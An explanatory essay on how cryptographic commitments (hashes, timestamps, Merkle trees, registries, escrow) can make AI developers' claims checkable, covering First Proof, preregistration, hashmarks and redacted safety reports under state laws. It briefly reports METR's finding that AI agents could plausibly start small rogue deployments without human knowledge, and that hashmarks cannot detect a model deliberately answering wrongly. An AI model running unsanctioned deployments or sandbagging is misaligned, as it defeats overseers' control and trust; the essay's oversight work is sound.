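OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company shared its attempts at 12:00 am on 14 February, one minute after the answers were due. The account doesn't mention an earlier hash. Even without one, it is implausible that OpenAI copied the answers, because they were encrypted until their release and nobody could have rewritten ten research proofs in a minute.

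Google DeepMind needed other evidence because it lacked internal permission to publish before the deadline and released its solutions only on 18 February. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) reports that the team e-mailed the solutions to the organisers at 11:07 pm on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline. Abouzaid later confirmed this publicly. The organisers thus acted as a timestamping authority, except that they received the files and not just a hash. The team mislabelled one file and left out one of its two solutions to the tenth problem, so the e-mail is not evidence of when that solution, which the team added later, existed. The omission didn't affect the team's total of six problems solved, because experts also accepted its other solution to the tenth.

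None of these dates shows whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Within a day, mathematicians were pointing to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February OpenAI had concluded that its published attempt at the second problem was wrong, and it now counted at least five attempts as likely correct.

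The dates also don't show how much help the model had. The organisers had asked participants to share complete transcripts. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts at some problems. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes a prompt for the sixth problem that told the model which type of argument to try. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. A hash of the finished proofs would not reveal this help, even if it were published at the right time. To document the help, a developer would have to save every transcript, including those of failed attempts, and commit to them as the work went on.

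For their second round, the organisers changed the design and ran four AI systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June, with no human input once a system had started (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Because the organisers collected all the answers, no developer had to prove when it had written one. The organisers also had problem authors register a statement of each problem's novelty and difficulty, so that they could not start calling a problem easy after a machine had solved it. The organisers tested only publicly available models and software built on them, so a developer that wants credit for an unreleased model still needs another way to date its work.

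### Credit for the Navier–Stokes result

First Proof had a deadline and organisers to enforce it. In ordinary research, two groups can work on the same problem for months and then disagree about who did what first.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

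If both sides had timestamped their drafts every week, they could now reveal them to show which text each side had by which date. The exact text matters because several related results were involved. Breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is a different theorem from breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, and OpenAI's proof covers fluids pushed by an outside force. A dated draft about the Euler equations would not show that its authors had also solved Navier–Stokes.

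Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen not to rush out a computer-checked proof alongside an unpolished paper. They could have used timestamps to establish a date without publishing either. But a public hash labelled "Navier–Stokes" would have revealed that an unpublished solution existed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suggests that knowing this might lead others to spend millions of dollars on language models to publish one first. With OpenTimestamps, researchers can keep the hash and its proof of date private until a dispute arises.

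Dates could establish that OpenAI's proof was independent only if they showed that it was older than Buckmaster's prompts and any rumours of his work. But the prompts came first, so a timestamp on the proof would not settle whether the model or the researchers had learned anything from them. An investigator would need to know what data the model was trained on, who could read the prompts, and what instructions the 10,000 agents received. Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what they mean when they say that they use customers' data to improve their models. If OpenAI had committed to its access logs and the agents' instructions at the time, an investigator could rule out later edits to them, but the commitments would not cover unrecorded conversations.

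### Plans fixed before a test

A developer that chooses its pass mark after seeing the score can pass almost any test. For example, after the model answered 34.5% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly, its developer could decide that only scores above 40% are worrying, drop some questions as ambiguous, or report the lowest score from several versions of the prompt.

Scientists guard against this with preregistration. They write down their question, data, measures and analysis before they have results, and file the plan where they cannot change it. A hash lets an evaluator do the same without revealing the plan, which might contain dangerous questions or help a developer train its model for the test.

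*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines whether official corrections to laws, internet standards and scientific papers had reached the datasets developers use to train language models. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of the 2,082 testable errors were still uncorrected. Before each step of the study, Sébastien Gracia, a co-founder of the French company Loxyn, wrote down his method, the accuracy his checks had to reach, and his predictions of the results. He hashed the plan and the scripts with SHA-256 and timestamped the list of hashes with OpenTimestamps.

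The Bitcoin block containing the timestamp came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. Those three were grading how serious the errors were, searching for the errors on the web, and testing a legal language model. Gracia acknowledges that his own logs are the only evidence that the plans for these three steps came before the results.

The delay probably has an innocent explanation. A hash isn't timestamped until it is included in a Bitcoin block, so a researcher who submits a plan and starts work immediately may have results before the block appears. Gracia could have avoided the problem by waiting for the block, or by also getting a token from a timestamping authority, which doesn't depend on a block. But because a block's time can be off by hours, a block dated ten minutes before the results would have been hardly better evidence than one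 dated ten minutes after.

A more serious weakness affects all seven steps. The block dates the plan independently, but the date of the first results comes from Gracia's logs. The datasets he studied were already public, and a dishonest researcher could analyse such data in private, write a plan to suit the results, timestamp it, and then repeat the analysis for the record.

Gracia's results make this unlikely in his case, because several of his predictions were wrong. For example, he predicted that a model trained on legal texts would prefer the uncorrected versions at least 5 percentage points more often than the model it was built from, but it preferred them 1.6 points less often. However, he admits that he made some predictions when he already knew part of the result, and concludes that preregistration here "establishes traceability, not bold predictions".

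Traceability helps an auditor see where a study departed from its plan. Gracia's rule for finding errors in the legal dataset failed its first check, with 24 of 30 cases confirmed. After reading the cases, he lengthened the rule but did not timestamp the new version, which then passed on all 30 cases in a fresh sample. His figure of 1,989 depends on the changed rule. He had also planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but instead used two AI systems that could see the earlier classifications. Gracia discloses both changes, but a reader with the timestamped plans could have found them even if he hadn't.

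Researchers can rule out a secret trial run by planning an experiment on something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use language models to label data. The aim is to limit p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting only that one. With a language model, a researcher can p-hack just by rewording the prompt. Under the proposed protocol, the researcher uses current models to settle the prompts and analysis, registers the plan with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and runs the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

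Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models compared food diaries from two days on which people's calorie intake did not differ overall. They tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also followed their own protocol, registering their plan on 25 March 2026 and then testing the first eligible model released after that date. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the new model.

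The protocol therefore stops many false results but lets about a quarter through. It also protects an outside auditor's plan better than a developer's, because a developer can test its next model for months before release and may already know the results.

### Committing to every answer

Suppose an AI lab wants to show that its model can forecast events. Each of five events will either happen or not happen by the end of the year, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The lab writes out all 32 forecasts, hashes each with a different nonce, and timestamps the hashes. On 31 December, one of the forecasts is right about all five events. The lab opens it and says nothing about the other 31.

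The opened forecast passes every check, since its hash matches and its timestamp is genuine. Unlike the 2008 election hoax, which needed a broken hash function, this trick works with any hash function. The lab can even do it with one published hash, by putting the 32 forecasts into a Merkle tree and publishing the root. It can then open the winning forecast with an inclusion proof of five hashes, which reveals nothing about the rest.

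A developer could use the same trick on a safety test. It could commit to ten evaluation plans with pass marks from 5% to 50%, wait for the score of 34.5%, and open the plan in which scores below 40% count as safe. The trick is most dangerous when there are few possible answers. It works much less well for the proofs in First Proof, because nobody can write out every possible proof of a hard theorem.

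A public list of commitments makes the trick easier to spot. The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that searches for formulas for mathematical constants, held a contest in July and published a table with every submission's SHA-256 hash, the submitter's name and the time. Anyone can see that two participants made more than 20 submissions each, and that the last entry arrived almost three minutes after the deadline. The table doesn't show which problem an entry addresses, so 20 hashes could be solutions to 20 problems or 20 drafts of one. This hardly matters when the organisers check each proof, but in a forecasting contest someone could submit all 32 forecasts and the table wouldn't show that they answered the same question.

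The remedy is a registry with one numbered entry per question, kept by someone independent of the labs. It could work like this:

1. The registrar publishes the questions with their numbers, the permitted answers, a closing time and a date for opening the entries.
2. Each lab submits at most one hash per question. The file behind it contains the lab's name, the question number, one answer and a nonce.
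3. The registrar publishes every hash and the time it arrived. If a lab may revise an entry before the closing time, the old hash stays visible and only the last one counts.
4. After the outcome, each lab opens all its entries. The registrar counts any unopened entry as wrong.

The lab in the example now has five entries, one for each event, and must answer yes or no in each. Random guessing still gives it only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Including the question number prevents the lab from using an entry for a different question. Including the lab's name prevents a rival from copying the hash, waiting for the lab to open it, and presenting the forecast as its own. The nonce is essential because without it, anyone could discover the lab's answer by testing both yes and no against the hash.

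A lab could still answer only the questions it finds easy, so the registrar should publish which ones it left blank. The registrar also has to check identities, or the lab could enter under 32 names. Auditors should give no credit for forecasts the lab timestamped elsewhere, because they cannot know how many others it made.

Test runs can be counted in the same way. If a model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, 14 runs give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a protocol for auditing AI research agents, which tests whether other agents can match an agent's result without seeing its experiments. The evaluators register the rules before the run and set a total allowance for error. Every audit they start uses up part of that allowance, even if it goes badly or they never finish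 it.

To detect hidden runs, Ning and colleagues rely on records that an independent party fixes before each run begins. They have not yet tested this part with an outside authority; they ran the paper's audits locally and issued no formal certificates.

### Hashmarks: benchmarks with hashed answers

Hashes can also let people check a model's answers without publishing the correct ones. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes this for questions on topics such as biological weapons and cyberwarfare, where an ordinary benchmark published with its answers would be a guide for attackers.

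In Bricman's protocol, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, and they hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts have answered it and their hashes agree, which the auditor can check without ever seeing a correct answer. The auditor then publishes the questions in plain text with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

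The answers have to match character for character, so Bricman recommends questions with a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The experts also can't use a secret nonce, because then the auditor couldn't compare their hashes and developers couldn't compute matching ones. Instead, they use the question as a salt, a public value that is hashed with the answer. The salt prevents an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashed answers for every question, but the attacker can still guess the answers to individual questions.

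Bricman defends against guessing by having the experts use a slow hash function, a type that websites use to store passwords and that deliberately takes a lot of time and memory. With the settings he suggests, one processor core computes about one hash per minute. An attacker could still try both answers to a yes-or-no question within about two minutes, but trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on a thousand cores. The slow hash also delays honest developers, since checking one answer to each of 1,000 questions takes a single core about 17 hours.

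Language models make guessing easier because an attacker can ask one to rank the candidate answers, then try the most likely first. If the right answer is among the top hundred, a single core finds it in under two hours. Bricman concedes that slow hashing and salting are the protocol's only defences against this. He argues that the answers in a hashmark need only take enough computation to recover that attackers look elsewhere, and that a model which ranks the right answer highly already has some of the knowledge. He also acknowledges that the protocol can't detect when a model deliberately answers wrongly.

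Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* describes a different way to check guesses at K4, the fourth coded passage on the Kryptos sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. The sculptor, Jim Sanborn, typed the solution into a new computer, which hashed it with SHA-256 and sent the hash to Google's Cloud Key Management Service. Such a service can combine a hash with a secret key that outsiders never obtain. Attackers then cannot test guesses on their own machines, and the operator can limit how many they submit. For a benchmark with short answers, this would protect the answers much better than a slow hash, but evaluators would have to trust the operator and could test their models only while the service was running.

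## Redacted safety reports and the full versions behind them

A redacted safety report is partly public from the start, unlike a forecast in a registry, which stays secret until its author opens it. The developer publishes the report with some passages removed and keeps the full version. Suppose a published report omits the model's score on dangerous biology questions because, the developer says, the figure would help attackers choose a model. Eighteen months later, somebody uses the model to plan an attack, and a regulator asks for the full version. The original score was 34.5%, which would show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer could change it to 4.5%, and the regulator would have nothing to compare the document with. If the developer had filed a hash of the full version on the day of publication, the regulator could detect the change.

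### What three state laws require

Three American states have passed laws under which developers will publish redacted safety documents. All three laws apply to frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of those risks.

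California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, allows developers to make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law's text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

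New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. It required large developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to two state bodies and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the law, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither requirement. It copies California's redaction rule almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Similarly, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists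 independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the requirements that California's legislators dropped to meet opponents' concerns.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering the Act's framework requirements. The redaction rule is in the same section of the Act, so the audit should also cover whether the developer followed that rule. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents.

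The state of Illinois sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for the report itself, the developer may still redact it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to keep one. It also lets the developer stop the auditor from taking away notes or copies.

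| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the developer must keep redacted information | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Outsider entitled to the unredacted version | None named | None named | The auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hash of the full version | Not required | Not required | Not required |

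None of the three laws requires a hash, so a developer can meet its retention duty by keeping a file that nobody outside the company can check.

The duty to keep records covers only information that a developer redacted from a published document. The laws require summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can omit information without showing that anything is missing. If a developer ran five tests and summarised two, the redaction rule doesn't clearly require it to keep the records of the other three.

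Regulators or developers could introduce hashes without new legislation. New York's law lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which might include a 64-character hash. Developers could also voluntarily promise in their published frameworks to file a hash with every redacted report. The state could enforce that promise, because all three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

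### Who vouches for the redactions

Readers of a redacted report currently depend on someone who has seen more of it than they have. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, took this role in October 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) found that the public version accurately indicated the redactions, and that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified them on balance. A hash can help check the first finding, which depends on comparing two documents, but the second requires judgement.

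METR's review also relied on other non-public evidence, some written and some spoken. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic could have made hash commitments to the written evidence and to each draft, but not to any conversation that nobody recorded.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which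 non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

METR states in the public report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participant. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It did not note the redaction of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also admits that it had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the release of its information.

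The statement is still quite valuable, since METR saw the material and made a specific claim under its own name. But it covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions, and a regulator investigating a different danger might care about a detail that METR reasonably thought minor. METR could help such readers by publishing a hash of each private report alongside the public one. If a company later let a regulator see its private report, the regulator could check that it was the one METR had finished in 2026. Silent exits are harder to handle, because a company could leave after METR had written its private report, and a hash published under the company's name would then reveal that it had taken part.

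*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

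A hash commitment would be useful even at level 1, where the auditor works mostly from the company's documents, because the company couldn't later show a different version to another auditor. It wouldn't raise the audit to a higher level, because a company can deceive an auditor with a document that has never changed. Ruling out deception requires independent evidence of what the company did.

Brundage and colleagues expect the public to get summarised or redacted audit reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full ones, so the auditor's independence is important. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses its auditor. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested letting audited companies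 pay for their audits but not choose the auditor, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI itself takes no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

### Committing to a report paragraph by paragraph

With a single hash of the full report, a regulator could check the document only by reading all of it. But a developer that wants to redact 12 paragraphs of a 200-paragraph report may be willing to show an auditor a redacted paragraph about biology but not another about its chip supply. A Merkle tree would let the auditor check the biology paragraph without seeing the other.

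1. The developer finishes the full report and numbers its paragraphs, counting each table or figure as a paragraph.
2. For each paragraph, it draws a new 32-byte nonce and hashes the nonce together with the report's name, the paragraph number and the text. This gives 200 leaves.
3. It combines the leaves into a Merkle tree and files the root with a state agency, along with the redacted report and the number of paragraphs. The agency records the date.
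4. With the redacted report, it publishes a data file. For each of the 188 public paragraphs, the file gives the text and the nonce. For each of the 12 redacted ones, it gives only the leaf and the reason for the redaction.
5. To open a redacted paragraph later, it gives the auditor that paragraph's text and nonce. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with the published leaf.

Three lines of the data file might look like this, with the long values cut short:

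```
57  public    "The test had 400 questions."      nonce 9c41...
58  redacted  reason: public safety              leaf  2be7...
59  public    "Two experts graded the answers."  nonce 07da...
```

Any reader can test the redacted report on the day it comes out. The reader computes 188 leaves from the public text, takes the other 12 from the file and uses them all to compute the root of the tree. If the result matches the root on file, the public paragraphs match the committed report word for word, and the developer has redacted only where it says it has. In METR's review of Anthropic's report, readers had to take a reviewer's word for this. Even with the hash check, readers would still need a reviewer to judge whether the redactions were justified, and the check can't detect a paragraph that the developer deleted before it built the tree.

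If the developer would rather not publish the leaves, it can file only the root. The auditor then needs an inclusion proof of at most eight hashes, or 256 bytes, to check paragraph 58. But the public can no longer check the redacted version for itself.

Developers often redact a number or a name and leave the rest of the paragraph readable. In the scheme above, the public couldn't check the readable part, because the leaf covers the whole paragraph and the developer has to withhold the leaf's nonce. The developer can solve this by splitting the paragraph into three pieces, with the redacted words as the middle one. Smaller pieces reveal more about what is missing, since a one-word gap after "the model was tested by" can only be a name.

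The agency should accept only one root for each report. Otherwise the developer could file roots for several full versions that differ only in the redacted paragraphs and later open whichever suited it, like the lab with 32 forecasts.

The auditor should choose which paragraphs to open, because a developer with one embarrassing redaction among the 12 could open only the other 11. An auditor who picked three at random would have a 25% chance of finding it, so it makes sense to insist on opening all 12 when there are so few. The auditor should also ask for any neighbouring paragraphs that affect the meaning of the redacted ones. For example, paragraph 58 might give a reassuring score from a test that paragraph 60 explains was faulty.

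A root would be especially useful in the Illinois audits, because an auditor whom the developer bars from copying anything could still ask to take the 32-byte root, which reveals nothing about the text. The Act requires the audit report to describe the nature of the information reviewed, and the auditor could list the root there. The next year's auditor, perhaps from another firm, could then check that the developer was still presenting the same document.

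### Why every paragraph needs its own nonce

Each paragraph needs its own nonce, although a single nonce for the whole report would be simpler. Readers need the nonces of the public paragraphs to check them, so a shared nonce would be public from the first day. Redacted text is often short and easy to guess from its surroundings, so anyone could then recover the score in paragraph 58 by testing every possible score against that paragraph's published leaf.

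Keeping the leaves private would only delay the problem until a redacted paragraph was opened. The auditor would then have the shared nonce and, from the inclusion proof, the leaf of the paragraph next to it, which might also be redacted.

If each paragraph has its own nonce, revealing the one for paragraph 57 doesn't help anyone guess the text of paragraph 58. Storing 200 nonces takes only 6,400 bytes. A developer could also generate them all from one secret key, using a keyed hash function that turns each paragraph number into a different nonce. Revealing some nonces would still not reveal the others. But anyone who stole the key could test guesses against every redaction in the report, and a developer that lost both the key and the nonces couldn't open any of the commitments.

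### A precedent from arms control

Arms control negotiators face a similar problem with higher stakes. A disarmament treaty usually requires a state to declare its weapons and military sites so that inspectors can verify the list. The state may refuse, because if the talks collapse, it will have given its adversaries a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), by Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten, proposes that the state commit to its complete declaration at the outset and reveal the sensitive parts in stages as diplomacy progresses. The paper applies the idea to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

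Inspections can test whether the declaration is true, which the cryptography can't do. When the state opens the entry for a site, inspectors can visit the site and check it against the entry. They can also look for sites that the declaration omits. If they find one, the state can't claim that it was about to declare it, because the declaration was fixed at the start. The state therefore has to decide on any lies before it knows where the inspectors will look.

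A developer that commits to a full safety report must settle what the report says before it knows which dangers will materialise or what an auditor will ask. When a redacted paragraph is revealed, an auditor can test it by repeating the experiment it describes. To check that the report is complete, the auditor can use computing bills or staff interviews to look for experiments the report omits.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A treaty gives inspectors a right to visit, but California's and New York's laws give outside auditors no right to see anything. Missile silos are also hard to move, whereas a developer can retire a model within a year or two, and nobody can repeat the test once the developer deletes the model.

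### Refusal and loss

A commitment is useless if the developer won't open it. The developer might refuse, claim to have lost the nonces, or legally delete the file once the five-year retention period ends. A developer that redacted a report in January 2027 could delete the redacted passages in January 2032, even if millions of people were still using the model. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, which developers must keep until five years after the model is withdrawn. Legislators could apply the same period to redacted safety reports and their nonces.

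The penalties are a more serious weakness. Each of the three laws lists the failures for which the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The lists include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to report a safety incident, but not failing to keep the unredacted information. If a developer's full report proved that it had misled the public, it could face a penalty for the false statement, but not, under these clauses, for losing the report. All three laws leave duties under other laws in place, and courts can sanction a party that destroys evidence it was obliged to keep. Even so, the largest penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

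A law that relied on commitments would need to specify what happens when a developer doesn't open one. It could set a deadline for opening a paragraph to an authorised auditor, make missing the deadline a violation in itself, and let the regulator assume that an unopened paragraph contains whatever would be most damaging to the developer. The last rule would remove the incentive to lose records deliberately. It would be harsh on a developer that lost its nonces by accident, but backups can prevent this.

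A sealed copy offers more protection. On the day it files the root, the developer could encrypt the full report and the nonces, leave the encrypted file with the state agency and give the key to an independent law firm. Neither could read the report alone, but together they could open it if the developer refused to produce it. Someone would have to check at the start that the encrypted file contained the report behind the root, or the developer could deposit gibberish. Developers may also object that a second copy gives thieves a second target.

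### Proof of retention

Companies may promise to preserve retired AI models, but outsiders have no way to check that they have. A 2026 proposal would let outsiders check without anyone making extra copies. A company would register a hash of the model file when it archives the model, then publish a short mathematical proof at regular intervals that it still has a file matching the hash. Anyone could check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file's contents.

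Publishing the old hash again wouldn't show that a company still has the file, because it could keep the hash and delete the file. Each check has to require something the company couldn't have prepared in advance. The usual approach is to divide the file into blocks and commit to them with a Merkle tree. On the day of each check, an unpredictable public number, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block, determines which blocks of the file the company must prove it has. If 5% of the blocks are missing, a check of 60 random blocks has a 95% chance of including at least one missing block. To keep the contents secret, the company publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it has blocks matching the tree, rather than the blocks themselves.

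Random checks would probably miss the loss of a single block, which matters for a safety report because that block could contain paragraph 58. Such schemes therefore store the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data so that the company can rebuild a few lost blocks from the rest. The company would then have to lose a large part of the stored data before anything became unrecoverable, and random checks would probably detect a loss that large.

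A safety report is small enough for a simpler method. While the auditor has access to the full report, they draw 20 random values, hash each one together with the whole report and its nonces, and take away the values and hashes, which total 1,280 bytes. Every three months for five years, the auditor sends the developer one of the values and asks for the matching hash. The developer can compute the hash only if it still has every byte of the report and nonces. If the developer saw the values beforehand, it could compute all 20 hashes and delete the report, so the auditor can't do the calculation on a computer that the developer controls.

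Neither method shows that the file was worth keeping. The proposal acknowledges that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it for decades, so an auditor has to examine the file when the company registers it. A proof of retention also cannot force a developer to show the file to anyone, but a developer that proved in March that it still had the full report could not credibly tell a regulator in April that it had lost the report years earlier.

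## Linking a safety evaluation to the model that was released

An auditor may check a full safety report against its hash, find the score of 34.5% unaltered, and still not know whether the report describes the model that people are using. The report gives the model's name. Customers select the same name and get answers from the developer's servers, but nobody outside the company can see which weights those servers have loaded. (Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour.)

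The name of a hosted AI model doesn't identify an exact version of the model. Ordinary software has more precise identifiers. For example, the full records in Anthropic's ledger identify an exact version of the source code.

### One name, many configurations

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a model's public name refers to a service with many parts. These include the weights, system prompts (standing instructions from the provider), misuse filters, search tools, server software and hardware. Providers often change these parts without changing the name. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model was called "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

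One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns each answer with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six OpenAI model names, using one account, one prompt and fixed settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The four names that include a date returned between 37 and 163, although researchers and auditors widely treat such names as frozen versions.

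These figures don't show that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times. The company hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it might change when a request reaches a different type of chip. An auditor therefore can't use the fingerprint to tell a new chip from a new model.

An outsider can test the service without the provider's help by asking it the same questions every month and comparing the answers. This may reveal an accidental change, but a provider that recognises the questions can tune a new model to answer them as the old one did.

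### A proposal in three steps

A proposal from August 2026 takes its inspiration from reproducible builds, a practice in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same bytes, and so the same hash. It has three steps:

1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each snapshot it deploys, as part of the model's ID, and runs the model in such a way that others can repeat its outputs exactly.
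2. The developer runs the tests for the model's system card, the safety document that comes with a release, inside a secure enclave. This is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read or alter. The recording includes complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and a remote attestation, which is a hardware-signed statement of the software that the enclave is running.
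3. The developer places a copy of the deployed system in escrow, with the same hash, and commits in advance to a schedule for opening it. For example, it might open the copy once publicly available models already surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks.

The identity hash needs no nonce for the weights, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. The developer needs to hash the weights in the form it serves, because providers often round weights to save memory, and the rounded file has a different hash.

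Publishing a hash doesn't prevent a developer from serving a different model. If outputs are repeatable, an auditor with access to the weights can check that they match the published hash, then enter a customer's prompt and see whether the model gives the same answer the customer received.

### Getting the same answer twice

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even when the developer turns off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. Starting with 4 + 4 gives a total of 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips add many values in parallel, and the order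 can depend on how many other customers' requests they are processing at the time.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this apparent noise is mostly predictable. Repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched bit for bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format served
- the way the work was divided among chips
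- the versions of the software
- the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the last of these varies much during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed weights that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. To repeat an answer that involved deliberate randomness, the auditor also needs the sampling settings and the random seed.

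Developers can instead use software whose results don't depend on the number of requests. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20%, and a newer one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reports minimal overhead.

The escrowed copy may stay closed for years, and by then the original chips could be hard to find. Cankaya's emulator, a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, could help. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched the results of four types of Nvidia chip exactly.

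### Recording the tests and opening the escrow

An enclave can record everything that passes through it, but not test runs that happen elsewhere. The second step therefore also needs a public count of the runs the developer started, like the registry for forecasts. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing attested benchmark results in a public registry, so users can check that they are using the audited model. Its prototype tested Llama-3.1, whose weights anyone can download.

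Developers are likely to resist the third step most, because the custodian would have to protect a very valuable file and nobody could take the weights back once they were public. Someone independent of the developer should decide whether the conditions for opening the copy have been met. Otherwise, the developer could always keep the copy closed by finding one more risk on which its model was ahead.

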